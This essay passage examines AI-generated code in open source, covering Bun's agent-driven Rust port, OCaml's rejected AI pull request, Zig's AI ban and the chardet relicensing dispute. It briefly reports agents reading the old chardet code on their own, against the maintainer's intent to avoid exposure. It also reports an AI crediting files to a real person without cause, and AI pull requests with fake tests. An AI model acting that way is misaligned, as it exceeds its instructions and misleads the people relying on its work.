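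The regressions show where the reply falls short. One of Bun's Zig functions read text two bytes at a time and ignored a single byte left over at the end. The Rust function that replaced it crashed the whole program when given a damaged text file with an odd number of bytes, which the old Bun would have read. A programmer who knew the Zig code could easily have read the Rust line and expected the old behaviour. Such mistakes were few for a program of this size, so knowledge of the Zig code was a good but incomplete guide to the Rust code.

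Sumner's reply applies only to people who knew the Zig version, and only while the Rust code resembles it. The team plans to restructure the code, and agents now propose most of the changes. The compiler in Naur's example lost its design over a decade of human patches. A project that takes in thousands of automated commits a month could lose its design much sooner, unless people who understand the design check that the changes fit. Naur's argument is therefore stronger against the way the team has maintained Bun since the port than against the port itself. It is also stronger against a fresh implementation, such as the new chardet, where knowing the old files helps much less.

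One participant in *Rejecting AI-generated code*, a 2026 discussion on the OCaml programming language's forum, reported that a division of their company had fully adopted AI code generation. Its code passed the tests, but serious security problems emerged later, and the developers no longer understood what they delivered. This is a single account without details, but it is what Naur would have predicted.

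Naur went too far in saying that nobody could rebuild a program's theory from its documentation alone, a claim he based on a few experiences with human teams. Coding agents now make useful changes to programs they have only just read, so the text must contain more of what matters than he thought. But it took ten years to see what became of his compiler, and nobody has yet been able to observe the agents' changes for that long.

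Naur also advised that a new team inheriting a dead program should discard its text and solve the problem afresh, because the programmers would build their own theory as they worked. When agents write the new program, people miss most of the learning that led Naur to recommend rewriting.

### Why OCaml's maintainers refused 13,000 lines

In November 2025, Joel Reymont offered OCaml's maintainers a pull request of more than 13,000 lines. It added debugging information in DWARF, a standard format that lets a debugger match a running program to its source code. Reymont wrote, "I did not write a single line of code," and said he had guided an AI over several days (quoted in stein, 2025). In *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, he reported that a debugger could now stop at chosen lines of an OCaml program and show its variables, although it displayed some kinds of data wrongly.

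Reymont had announced the plan on the forum, in *Artisanal Coding Is Dead, Long Live Artisanal Coding!*. One reply advised him to show the work to people who knew the compiler before he spent more time on it. Another pointed out that developers of OxCaml, an extended version of OCaml, were already building the same feature, and invited him to help. Reymont wrote that the change was massive but would be "fun to review". He also wrote, "It's my code and my responsibility!"

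Some of the files Reymont submitted named Mark Shinwell, an OxCaml contributor, as their author. When someone asked why, Reymont said the AI had decided to do that and he "didn't question it". He could not explain why the name was there, whereas a person with Naur's kind of theory can explain why each part of a program is there.

Gabriel Scherer, one of OCaml's maintainers, closed the pull request. 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request* lists his reasons:

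- A tool that credits its code to real people creates doubt about who owns the copyright.
- Nobody had discussed the design with the maintainers first.
- The project had too few reviewers for a change of this size.
- Somebody would have to maintain the code for years.
- The OxCaml developers' version was under way but not yet ready to merge.

OCaml's rules now exclude "low-effort productions of code that contributors do not understand", but they do not ban AI tools. One person in the same forum discussion argued for judging contributions by their quality and requiring contributors to be open about the tools they use.

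Bun's port was nearly 80 times as large as Reymont's pull request, and it went in because Sumner, who made it, could also merge it. Few of Scherer's objections would have stopped him, since he could settle the design himself, he had agents to do most of the reviewing, and his own team would maintain the result. Scherer's objections were largely about the burden on OCaml's maintainers, who did not want to be stuck with the code. Their reluctance also protected OCaml's users. Users lose that protection when maintainers are happy to take on unread code, as Bun's were.

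Outsiders' code seldom gets that far. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers rarely merge the pull requests they flag as slop and typically close them within three days. Contributors had disclosed their use of AI in only 14% of these cases, whereas Sumner was open about his. A maintainer of a tool for the Julia language closed one such pull request, *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl*, and told the contributor that, if the project wanted 20,000 lines of unreviewed code with fake tests, "I could do it myself". If a maintainer does this in a project with no second reviewer, nobody is in a position to close the pull request.

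### Reading, speed and notice

Critics of Bun's port often treat three complaints as one: that people read too little of the code, that the port happened too fast, and that users had too little warning. A slower release would address the complaint about speed but do much less about the other two.

A delay before release does not mean that anyone has read the code. By July, Bun had about 780,000 lines of Rust. If a reviewer can follow 300 lines an hour, five people reading full time would need 13 weeks. The stable release came 14 weeks after the merge, so Bun's team could have read it all once, but only by giving up nearly all other work while agents kept changing the code. Some programmers doubt that anyone needs to read the code. Willison quotes Paul Dix, who argued in August that with good direction and a system for verifying the results, AI can keep refining complex software "until it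 just works". If Dix is right, the complaint about unread code is much weaker, whatever the release date.

Time helps expose faults that show up in use. In May, Sumner was confident enough to merge the port but not to release it, and testers of the early builds found regressions before they reached users of the stable version. Objections to the speed are therefore stronger against the 11 days before the merge, when outsiders had little chance to comment, than against the release. Waiting also left users of the stable version with the old faults for longer, and the trial missed some new ones, such as the HTTP/2 regression.

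Whether users know about a rewrite depends on whom the maintainer tells. Developers who follow Bun knew about its port to Rust within days, and yt-dlp's maintainers passed the news to their own users. But many people rely on Bun without having chosen it, including Claude Code's users, who began receiving the Rust version three weeks before Sumner published his detailed account of it. Sumner took it as a good sign that barely anyone noticed. This suggests that little broke, but users who didn't notice the change hadn't agreed to it.

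Users could learn little about the Rust rewrite from Bun's version number. By a common convention, the first number goes up when a release breaks existing uses and the second when it adds features. Bun went from 1.3.14 to 1.4.0, so a user who saw only the number would have expected new features. Some early Rust builds kept the number 1.3.14. Electrobun's developer, by contrast, called his new version 2.0.

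Maintainers could give users better notice without delaying a release. In the OCaml discussion, one participant suggested asking projects what share of their contributions involve AI, whether people review every change, and what the project has done to protect quality. A maintainer could answer these questions in a paragraph of the release notes.

Users also need to be able to act on the information. yt-dlp had other runtimes, and Electrobun's developer could build one. Users without those options could have stayed safely on the Zig version only if Bun's team had kept fixing it. That would have meant maintaining two large programs in two languages, though promising only security fixes for a year would have taken much less work. Such a promise would have let cautious users wait while others tried the new code, which a later release date could not have done.

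## The view that review is for training contributors

Zig, the language Bun abandoned in May 2026, has one of the strictest bans on AI of any large open source project. Contributors may not use language models to write code, report problems or comment on the bug tracker, even to translate their own comments. Two weeks before Sumner merged the port, Loris Cro, who handles community matters at the foundation behind Zig, defended the ban in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026). He criticized the quality of AI-written code, but his main argument was that Zig's developers review newcomers' work in the hope of gaining trusted colleagues, and that AI-written submissions are a poor way to find them.

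### Contributor poker

Helping a newcomer with a first pull request often takes more work than the change is worth to the project. Cro says a maintainer could often make the change herself with less effort. Zig's developers still try to help newcomers finish imperfect work, though it might seem sensible for a project with more pull requests than it can handle to accept only those that need no help.

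Zig's maintainers expect the effort they put into review to help the project later, because a contributor who stays gets to know the code, needs less supervision and takes on work the core team has no time for. Cro mentions Ryan Liptak, whose work lets Zig programmers set a Windows program's icon, and Frank Denis, who worked on Zig's cryptography library. The maintainers also expect contributors to stay responsible for their code for a while after the merge, so that someone who understands it is around when a fault appears. Cro calls this "contributor poker", after the card players' saying that "you play the person, not the cards".

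Suppose, to use invented numbers, that helping a newcomer takes a maintainer five hours longer than doing the work herself, and that one newcomer in 20 stays and eventually saves the project 200 hours. Each newcomer then saves the project ten hours on average, twice the extra time she spent. Now suppose that an equal number of people arrive with AI-written pull requests and that none of them stays. If the maintainer cannot tell the two groups apart, only one in 40 of the people she helps will stay. She meets as many good contributors as before, but the average saving falls to five hours, so helping newcomers no longer saves time overall.

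Zig had too few reviewers even before AI added to their work, and some good pull requests waited so long that the people who sent them may have lost interest. The project then began receiving AI-written code that did not compile, and first pull requests of 10,000 lines. Some contributors denied using AI, but their answers to reviewers' questions contained mistakes typical of a chatbot. Cro accepts that somebody could use AI and still be a good contributor, but he thinks it is irrational to bet on AI users when plenty of other people come without that risk.

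Willison (2026) went further, writing that even if an AI helps someone submit a perfect pull request, reviewing it does nothing to bring Zig new, trustworthy contributors. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) quotes this as Zig's own position, but the words are Willison's. Cro's version is easier to defend because it is about what is likely, which allows for exceptions. A person who studies an AI-written change until she can explain every line has learned something about Zig, and a reviewer's questions could teach her more.

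Most projects that ban AI don't give Cro's reason. Robles and German collected AI policies from 209 projects and found 42 that prohibited AI contributions. Of these, 34 cited the burden on maintainers and 14 cited contributors' learning.

### Why the ban does not depend on detection

Some critics objected that Zig cannot enforce its ban because nobody can reliably tell whether an AI wrote a piece of code. Cro replied that they had missed the point. He did not explain why, but the reason follows from the bet. Zig's developers have to decide, over months of discussion, whether an author understands the code and deserves more of their time, and they can do that without knowing where a file came from. An author who only passes on a chatbot's answers is likely to give this away, as several did. If someone uses AI in secret but can defend the design and repair it a year later, Zig has gained the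 kind of contributor it wanted. The ban also turns away honest people who prefer to work with agents, so fewer AI-written pull requests reach the reviewers.

Detection matters much more when a project pays for contributions. ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, began paying outsiders for substantial contributions in 2022. By the end of 2025 it had paid $51,180, nearly half in 2025 alone. Some of the people it paid contributed again, and some eventually joined the team.

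ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026) recounts that the team decided in 2025 not to pay for AI-generated work. It still welcomed the code, but the people who sent it had not spent much time learning how ESLint worked. To separate human from AI contributions, the team asked people to disclose their use of AI, but some did not. As models improved, the team's own checks for AI use became less reliable. Other people began publicly accusing contributors of using AI and privately warning Nicholas Zakas, ESLint's creator. In November 2026, when AI-generated pull requests dominated the project, the team ended the contributor pool. Zakas wrote that the growing expense was not the reason.

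ESLint's maintainers had to judge each contribution when they paid for it, and a wrong judgment either rewarded someone who had learned little or insulted someone who had worked hard. Zig's maintainers can change their minds about a contributor at any time and lose only the hours they have already spent.

### What the argument implies for a rewrite

Cro was writing about contributors' pull requests. Applying his argument to a maintainer who uses agents to replace a whole project is an inference, and it holds better in some respects than in others.

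A rewrite can make what earlier contributors learned less useful. They lose more in a fresh implementation than in a port, though a port may also require them to learn a new language. Either way, the project keeps their judgement and understanding of the problem, which matter most in contributor poker. A change of language may also attract more contributors than it drives away, as Prisma's preference for Bun's Rust code suggests.

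The loss of practice is probably more serious. A rewrite by hand would have produced a year's worth of tasks, and the people who did them would have learned the new program thoroughly. When agents do the same work in 11 days, outsiders have almost no chance to take part.

A maintainer with capable agents also has less reason to look for a successor. In Cro's account, maintainers put more effort into a newcomer's first pull request than it is worth because the project needs more work than the core team can do. If agents can do that work, maintainers have less to gain from the newcomer. Andrew Lamb, the DataFusion maintainer, comes close to saying this in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026). He used to give new contributors priority, partly because his projects "needed coding capacity". Those projects now receive far more code than their maintainers can review.

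Users still need someone who can succeed the maintainer, because agents cannot take over the publishing account if its only holder falls ill or loses interest. A maintainer could work alone with agents for ten years, and users might not notice a problem until the maintainer stopped. Bun faces less of this risk than most projects because Anthropic can hire a replacement for anyone who leaves. The risk is greater for small volunteer projects.

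### Whom maintainers now choose to help

Lamb published his plan in October 2026, after the number and size of pull requests had overwhelmed him for a year. Some contributors had opened more than ten in a day. When he commented on a pull request, he often got what looked like an unedited AI reply within minutes. He learned little from these replies and doubted that the contributors learned more. He spent so much time on newcomers that long-standing contributors waited weeks for a review.

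He now plans to favour four kinds of pull request:

- those from people who actually use the software, who know which changes would be useful and have a reason to finish them
- those from people who have contributed before
- those that another contributor has already approved
- those from GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable record on other projects

Like Cro, Lamb invests time in people, but he mostly wants evidence that they are serious first. He admits that this creates a chicken-and-egg problem for newcomers with no record, but is confident that motivated ones "will find a way". That may be true of a programmer whose employer depends on DataFusion, but a student with a new account and no practical use for a database engine fits none of the four groups unless another contributor approves her work first.

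Lamb also thinks newcomers need maintainers less now, because AI tools teach programming faster than an overworked reviewer can. He is probably right about programming in general, but a chatbot cannot give a newcomer the history of good work that would make Lamb trust her with his project.

Maintainers also lose a source of motivation when newcomers stop learning from them. At the EuroPython 2026 programming conference, pyOpenSci, which supports scientific Python software, brought together 15 maintainers of scientific Python and Linux projects. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) reports that, over more than two hours, the maintainers kept returning to the loss of human connection, though the organisers had expected to hear about the time it takes to review AI-assisted code. Many had enjoyed helping someone turn a bug report into a first fix, and that enjoyment had kept them going.

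Suspicion of AI use had also damaged the maintainers' dealings with human contributors. One maintainer told a contributor that a submission looked AI-written, and the contributor replied that they had written it themselves the night before. Wasser also describes "false empowerment", in which contributors with an agent feel so self-sufficient that they never think to talk to the maintainers. The group was small, and some members refused to use AI while others relied on it heavily. Judging by their accounts, the number of mentors could fall along with the number of newcomers.

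Both problems have appeared in Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on open source projects under a mentor. In *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) screened three years of messages on the mentors' private mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators. One mentor chose an applicant with a convincing proposal, then found that the person could not use Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code. Another heard from a newcomer who could not submit any more pull requests until their AI allowance renewed. Mentors spent more of their time checking work and enforcing rules, and one organisation left the programme because it could not keep up.

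The same interviews weaken Willison's claim that AI-assisted work trains nobody. When code looks AI-written, one mentor asks the contributor why they chose that approach and how they checked it. The answers show whether the contributor understands the code and what the mentor should teach next. Xing and colleagues conclude that rules about whether contributors understand their code suit mentoring better than rules about who or what wrote it. They interviewed no newcomers, so the evidence on learning comes from mentors' impressions.

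Projects can also set aside work for people to learn on. Many label easy tasks "good first issue" to attract beginners, and *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) warns that coding agents could take over these tasks. LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler components, forbids AI tools on tasks with that label but allows them elsewhere.

### When complaints become pull requests

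Miguel de Icaza has had a better experience. He maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for adding a command-line window to an app. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. The early AI fixes he saw, mostly in other people's copies of his code, hid symptoms without repairing the cause. Over the past year, most of the AI fixes he has seen have been close to right.

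For decades, maintainers answered complaints with "patches welcome", knowing that most users would never learn an unfamiliar codebase well enough to send one. De Icaza now gets detailed pull requests from people who would once have filed bug reports. Even when the code needs work, he values it as proof that a real user ran into a real problem. He runs two AI review tools on each submission before reading it closely, and pays for them himself. If the contributor of an important fix stops responding, he finishes the work himself.

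umputun (2026), in *The open source renaissance in the age of AI*, describes a similar improvement after more than ten years of maintaining projects, and includes the questions and suggestions people send as well as their code.

De Icaza also points to a drawback of strict rules. He offered a small, tested bug fix to Godot, a game engine, and disclosed that he had used AI. Godot rejected it under its AI rules. His team keeps 60 to 80 such improvements in its own copy of Godot, where other users do not benefit from them. Similarly, before the port, Bun's team changed its private copy of Zig so that Bun compiled four times as fast, and said it did not plan to offer the code to Zig because of the ban. The ban may have made no difference there, because one of Zig's core contributors said the project would have refused the patch anyway for language design reasons.

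In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (2026), a maintainer named Neil describes three AI-written corrections to spelling and grammar from someone who had never dealt with his project. The changes were correct, but he closed all three because he thought the sender made them to improve a GitHub profile, and he did not want to encourage that kind of contributor. De Icaza would probably have merged them, since he judges a change by whether it helps his users.

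De Icaza's account is evidence against the claim that AI-written contributions are useless, but it is weaker evidence against Cro's argument. He describes people who report problems well and sometimes disappear, and he mentions none who later shared the maintenance work with him. His methods work as long as he is there to repair unfinished fixes and pay for the reviews.

### Whether AI brings in newcomers who stay

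*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) partly tests de Icaza's claim that complaints are turning into fixes. The study compared activity in 294 popular projects in 2025 with a prediction based on the previous two years. Pull requests were 6.8% above the prediction, and issues, where users report bugs or request features, were 8.1% below it. That looks like people sending fixes instead of complaints.

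The details fit his account less well. Of about 520 extra pull requests a week, only about 25 came from people who contributed to a project exactly once. The fall in issues also came from repeat contributors, while one-time contributors filed slightly more than expected, though that could be chance. Much of the shift may therefore have happened among people who already took part. But a newcomer who sent ten AI-written pull requests in a day would also count as a repeat contributor, so the figures do not rule out a large number of newcomers. The evidence on issues is also weak, because the same method found an apparent effect when the researchers pretended that the change had begun a year earlier.

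Projects also merged pull requests from one-time contributors 18% less often than predicted, or roughly 40% of the time instead of 50%. AI makes it easier to send a first pull request, but a rejection may discourage the sender from trying again.

Two larger studies tracked newcomers after a project itself adopted coding agents. *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 603 projects that adopted an agent with similar projects that did not. The number of newcomers did not fall significantly, and newcomers were as likely to stay as before. *Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) examined 11,097 repositories and found no significant change in the number of human contributors, but newcomers' share of participation fell by 3.7 percentage points. Both results can be true if agents' pull requests add to total participation,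 because newcomers' share would then fall even if their number did not.

These results count against a simple version of Cro's worry, in which newcomers disappear as soon as projects adopt agents. They are weaker evidence about training, because a count of newcomers includes both people who learned the code and people who only forwarded an agent's output. Adopting an agent is also a much smaller step than letting agents replace the whole program.

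There is little evidence that AI brings a second maintainer to very small projects. In *From Conversation to Contribution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed 608 repositories before and after their developers began using AI assistants. The average number of active contributors rose from 1.4 to 1.7, but the typical repository still had one. The researchers did not find that participation broadened in the same way among 114 larger, more mature repositories.

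*Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), a study of software for building AI agents, found that contributors who had not returned within 90 days seldom did so later. One project kept 69% of its early contributors, but more than half of that group had ties to Microsoft. The study concluded that people return more because they depend on the software in their own work than out of loyalty. This supports Lamb's decision to put actual users first, and gives some hope that de Icaza's contributors, who also tend to be users, will stay.

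It takes much longer than 90 days to become a maintainer. Someone who sent a first AI-assisted pull request in 2025 has had less than two years to earn the right to publish releases. ESLint found several of its current team members through the programme it has now closed, and Zakas wrote that it "is yet to be seen" whether AI-assisted contributors will become as dedicated.

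## The view that a rewrite needs a new name

Mark Pilgrim wrote chardet in 2006 and withdrew from the public internet in 2011. Dan Blanchard, the kind of successor maintainers hope to find, has been responsible for every release since July 2012, working in his spare time. On March 2, 2026, he released version 7.0.0, which replaced all the old code with code written by Claude and moved the library from a copyleft licence to a permissive one. Two days later, Pilgrim reappeared to object that Blanchard had no right to change the licence.

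The dispute was mostly about copyright, but some critics also objected to the reuse of the name. They argued that even if the new code was not derived from the old, people who had asked for the old chardet were getting a different program. A court could rule for Blanchard on copyright without addressing this objection.

### A licence that one maintainer could not change

Computers store text as numbers, and an encoding determines which character each number stands for. The number 233 is é in a common Western European encoding and й in a Russian one. Many files do not record their encoding, so programs use chardet to guess it. Blanchard counts over 130 million downloads of chardet a month.

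Pilgrim translated chardet from Mozilla's browser code and published it under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL). Copyright normally lets authors forbid copying. Copyleft, as Hatta explains in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), uses that power to keep modified versions under the same terms. The LGPL is a mild form of copyleft. A company may use an LGPL library in a closed product, but must share its changes if it distributes a modified version of the library. The MIT licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice.

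In 2015 Guido van Rossum, who created Python, considered adding chardet to the language's standard library, but the LGPL ruled it out. Blanchard could not change the licence alone, because others also held copyright in the code. Debian's records list Netscape, the Mozilla Foundation, Pilgrim and Ian Cordasco alongside him. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes Blanchard as writing in 2021, "we don't really have a way to relicense it." To change the licence without everyone's agreement, he needed new code that did not derive from the old.

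### Five days with Claude

Blanchard also wanted a faster library. The old design ran dozens of small detectors side by side, each reading the text byte by byte and keeping its own confidence score. Version 6.0.0, released on February 22, added 38 languages and therefore more detectors, and the library's speed on his tests fell from 55 files a second to 11.

He typed the requirements for a replacement on his phone. It had to keep the same public interface, so that other programs could call it as before. It had to be fast and accurate, need no other packages, and not be based on any GPL or LGPL code. He also specified from the start that it should "still be called chardet, as the plan is to replace chardet."

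Blanchard estimates that rewriting chardet by hand would have taken him months at best, while rewriting it with Claude took five days. He also expected people to doubt that code he wrote himself was independent, because he had worked with the old code for more than a decade. He started Claude in an empty repository and told it not to look at the existing chardet code or use any code under the GPL or LGPL.

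The new version passes text through 12 stages. Each stage either identifies the encoding or removes some candidates, and a late stage compares pairs of neighbouring bytes with statistics for the remaining encodings. The old detectors are gone, and the package has about 4,000 lines of Python.

chardet's *Changelog* (2026) describes version 7.0.0 as 41 times faster than 6.0.0 when compiled and 28 times faster as ordinary Python. Higher figures are also in circulation. Hatta gives 48 times, and chardet's current documentation gives 315 times, which describes later releases. The new version identified 96.8% of 2,179 test files correctly. The changelog calls this a gain of 2.3 percentage points, but Blanchard's own post gives version 6.0.0 a score of 88%, which would make the gain nearly nine points.

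### What Claude saw of the old code

Developers traditionally use a clean room to show that new code is independent. One team studies the old program and writes a specification, and a second team, which never sees the old code, writes a new program from that specification. Compaq used this method in 1982 to recreate the built-in software of IBM's personal computer.

Blanchard calls his process an approximation. He wrote the specification and knew the old code well, and Claude was also very familiar with that code. When he later asked Claude to describe chardet from memory, its answer explained most of the design but left out several detectors and got a formula wrong.

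He then searched the transcripts of the rewrite for every time Claude had looked at old source code. On the first day, an agent tried to open his copy of the old project, and he refused permission. He deliberately sent Claude to three old files, mostly for facts such as which languages use which encodings. He says he wrote nearly all of what those files contain. He also had Claude check how programs call the older versions.

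The most serious exposure came on February 27. Blanchard had asked for the new version to accept some of the old one's settings, and agents decided on their own to read all 567 lines of the old main file. According to Git's records, Blanchard had written 510 of those lines and Pilgrim 32. Claude had finished the new detection engine two days earlier, so this file could not have shaped it, but Blanchard admits it was "exactly the kind of exposure I was trying to avoid". In his first reply to Pilgrim, he had said he started with no access to the old source tree.

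### Pilgrim's objection and Fontana's answer

Pilgrim argued that calling version 7 a complete rewrite was irrelevant, because the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the LGPL code. He said that they had modified a licensed work and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, quotes Blanchard's reply, in which he agreed that he had not kept knowledge of the old code separate from the writing of the new code. But Blanchard called the clean room "a means to an end" and said he could show by measurement that the new code was independent.

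American law gives Blanchard some support. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 case about a clean-room rewrite, the court set aside the elements dictated by efficiency or outside constraints and compared only what remained of the two programs. Under that test, having seen the old code does not make a new program derivative unless some protected part of the old code survives in it. Chardet contains many facts that the test would set aside, such as which plain character replaces a curly quotation mark in an encoding that lacks one.

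Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the LGPL, reached a similar conclusion in late March. He saw no basis for requiring chardet 7.0.0 to use the LGPL because, as far as he knew, nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected material that survived from earlier versions. He said the comment was not legal advice. In the longer version that Willison quotes, Fontana adds that he would probably not have chosen the MIT licence himself, even after a rewrite without AI.

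Copyright can protect a program's structure as well as its exact text. Corbet gives the example of an AI translating chardet into Lisp, an unrelated programming language. Hardly a line would match, yet most people would agree that the translation derived from the original. Blanchard's best argument is therefore that the rewrite no longer uses the old arrangement of parallel detectors. A port like Bun's, which deliberately keeps the old structure, would be much harder to defend as independent.

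### Why a low similarity score proves little

Blanchard measured similarity with JPlag, a tool that teachers use to find plagiarism in programming assignments. It ignores layout and variable names and looks for matching runs of tokens, the small units such as brackets and keywords that make up code. Most pairs of consecutive older releases were over 80% similar. Between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 the average similarity was 0.04% and the maximum 1.30%. The tool found three short matches, one of them between two lists of entirely different imports.

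The maximum similarity is a better guide than the average. Version 6.0.0 carried over the old detection code, and Blanchard agrees that the LGPL still applied to that version. But its average similarity to version 5.2.0 was only 3.3%, because he had added so much other code. The maximum was 80%.

Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, tested what such scores can prove. "Source-conditioned" means that the agent had the original code in front of it. The researchers chose six copyleft Python projects:

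- a face-swapping tool
- a speech generator
- a translator for scientific PDFs
- an installer for private networks
- an AI agent for browsing and coding
- a program that removes language models' refusals

Agents rewrote each project and then corrected their code using a fixed set of tests. No person edited the code. Fifteen of the 69 rewrites were of the face-swapping tool and served to compare five agents and three sets of instructions. For the other 54, three agents each redesigned all six projects from scratch three times.

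Of those 54 redesigns, 42 were less than 25% similar to the original, and 34 of those 42 also passed the tests. To find out how JPlag scores unrelated code, the researchers compared rewrites of different projects and got scores of up to 10.5%. Twenty-two of the 54 redesigns scored 10.5% or less when compared with their own originals.

A low score is evidence of independence only if a rewrite made from the original would be unlikely to score low, and in this study such rewrites often did. Scores also varied widely between identical attempts. Claude redesigned the network installer three times and scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%, so a maintainer could run an agent several times and publish only the lowest score. A high score is still good evidence of copying.

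Moumoula and colleagues wrote that chardet's score fits either explanation, and they took no side. Its maximum of 1.30% is lower than the lowest average in their study, 1.8%. This helps Blanchard only a little, because most of the six projects rely heavily on other people's machine-learning libraries, while chardet's value is in its own algorithms. The researchers also did not have any agent work from a specification alone, so it is unknown how much lower the scores would be without access to the original.

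The researchers also looked for other traces of the original, such as the libraries a program imports and its distinctive constants. Rewrites shared many more of these with the original than unrelated projects did. But when one of the researchers wrote a separate program for each task, those programs shared about as many, since a face-swapping tool, for example, needs much the same libraries whoever writes it.

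They recommend asking for records of how the code was written. By that standard, Blanchard's transcripts are better evidence than his percentages, partly because they include facts that count against him. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the open source lawyer Meeker calls Blanchard's notes thoughtful and transparent. But the transcripts cannot show how much of the old chardet code Claude drew on from its training.

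### No court has ruled

No court has decided whether an AI rewrite of this kind derives from the original. The closest ruling came on September 16, 2026, when a US appeals court rejected a claim by programmers whose code was used to train GitHub's Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. Miller (2026) held in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that the tools create new works that never contained authors' names and copyright notices, rather than removing them from existing works.

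The phrase "new works" helps Blanchard less than it seems to, because the case concerned a separate law on removing copyright information. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) calls that law a narrow provision. The judges did not decide when AI-written code is close enough to an older program to infringe its copyright.

In *Recreating Adobe*, Guadamuz (2026) would not be surprised to see lawsuits now that a developer has used AI to rebuild several of Adobe's commercial programs. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends copyleft, is studying the chardet case and will publish its results. Bradley Kuhn, who leads the study and posts as bkuhn, expects it to take a long time and advises anyone using chardet commercially to call their lawyer in the meantime.

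Most users face little legal risk, because the LGPL does not restrict running a program. A company that modifies version 7 and ships it in a closed product faces more risk, because it relies on a permission that Blanchard may have had no right to give. He has since moved chardet to 0BSD, a licence with no conditions. That avoids the question of whether anyone can own copyright in AI-written code, but it does not help if the code belongs partly to Pilgrim.

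If courts do side with Blanchard, copyleft will protect much less than it used to. Hatta argues that copyleft always depended on rewriting a program being more work than obeying its licence, and that AI is removing this difference, starting with small libraries. Blanchard accepts the concern as legitimate. He answers that free software began with reimplementation, when the GNU project rewrote Unix, and that many GNU contributors had seen the code they were replacing. A rule strict enough to forbid chardet 7 might have forbidden some of their work too.

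Some projects have reacted by switching to copyleft licences. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports that Asahi Linux, which brings Linux to Apple's computers, changed its licence after seeing AI-assisted "license laundering". If Hatta is right, the new licence will protect Asahi less than it would have a few years ago.

### What people trust when they trust a name

A Python project names its dependencies in a list, and the way it writes each entry decides whether a rewrite gets in:

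```
chardet          # any version: a fresh install gets 7.0.0
chardet>=5,<7    # only versions before the rewrite
chardet==5.2.0   # exactly one version
```

A developer who listed chardet as a dependency years ago, without limiting the version, agreed in advance to whatever its maintainer published later. In ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*, Luka Kladaric objects to releasing the rewrite under the same name. He writes that chardet's value is in its name, which people have come to trust over years and which thousands of projects already list as a dependency. He argues that if the new code is independent, it should have its own identity, even if that makes it harder for projects to switch. Jonathan LaCour, writing for the cloud company Mission Cloud, thought that a new name would have made the affair "a big fat nothing-burger". Corbet also thought that a new module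 called "detectchar" would have caused much less controversy.

Kladaric's argument points to a tension in Blanchard's position. To escape the LGPL, Blanchard has to maintain that chardet 7 is "a different program that solves the same problem", but he also has to present it as the next version of the program people already use so that they get it automatically.

He can consistently hold both views if the name refers to the job chardet does for other programs. Maintainers often replace the inner workings of their software, and few users of chardet care how it recognises Japanese. But people also choose a package for its long record of use, which a rewrite resets. Electrobun's developer made this complaint about Bun.

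chardet's original release note called version 7.0.0 a "drop-in replacement" with the same package name and public interface. This was only partly true. The note itself said that the new version accepts two old settings but ignores them. It did not mention that some encodings now had different names, which could break a program that checks for a particular name. Version 7.1.0 restored the old names nine days later. Version 7.0.1 had already fixed an error in which chardet mistook the identifiers that Git gives to changes for text in UTF-7, a rare encoding. The fixes came quickly, but people whose projects accepted any version were the ones who tested the new code.

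Blanchard considered a new name but rejected it because he wanted everyone to benefit from the faster version. With a separate package, he would have had to add warnings to the old one and wait for projects to switch, and some never would. He is probably right that some would never switch, since most projects in the study of abandoned npm packages never removed them. He also argues that making such a popular library much faster could save a measurable amount of energy.

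The essay *You never actually own a project* sides with Pilgrim and treats a maintainer as someone who looks after a project for the next generation. On this view, Blanchard's control of the PyPI account lets him publish under the name but does not entitle him to change what the name stands for. Yet looking after a project also includes repairing a design that no longer works, and nobody had done more of that for chardet than Blanchard.

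### How the rewrite reached Cookiecutter

Audrey Feldroy's *Cookiecutter, Chardet, and the Cascade* describes what the release meant for a maintainer downstream. Feldroy maintains Cookiecutter, a tool that creates new software projects from templates. Cookiecutter uses another of her packages, binaryornot, to tell text files from other files, and binaryornot used chardet.

She had just published two releases of Cookiecutter when she noticed it was printing a warning about chardet versions. She traced the warning to binaryornot, which accepted only chardet versions below 7. The limit had kept the new code out, as such limits should, but she still had to decide what to do.

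Raising the limit would have meant changing one number. Feldroy thought the AI-assisted rewrite looked promising and was eager to try it. But she read about the licence dispute, saw valid arguments on both sides and did not want to get involved. She tried an alternative library, then removed chardet altogether so that her users would not have to worry about licences.

She replaced it with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a machine-learning tool had learned from examples. The first version, in binaryornot 0.5.0, made mistakes. She corrected what she could and added checks of file names and of the identifying bytes at the start of many files, so a planned small fix became version 0.6.0. When she wrote her account, she was not yet comfortable giving the new binaryornot to Cookiecutter's users.

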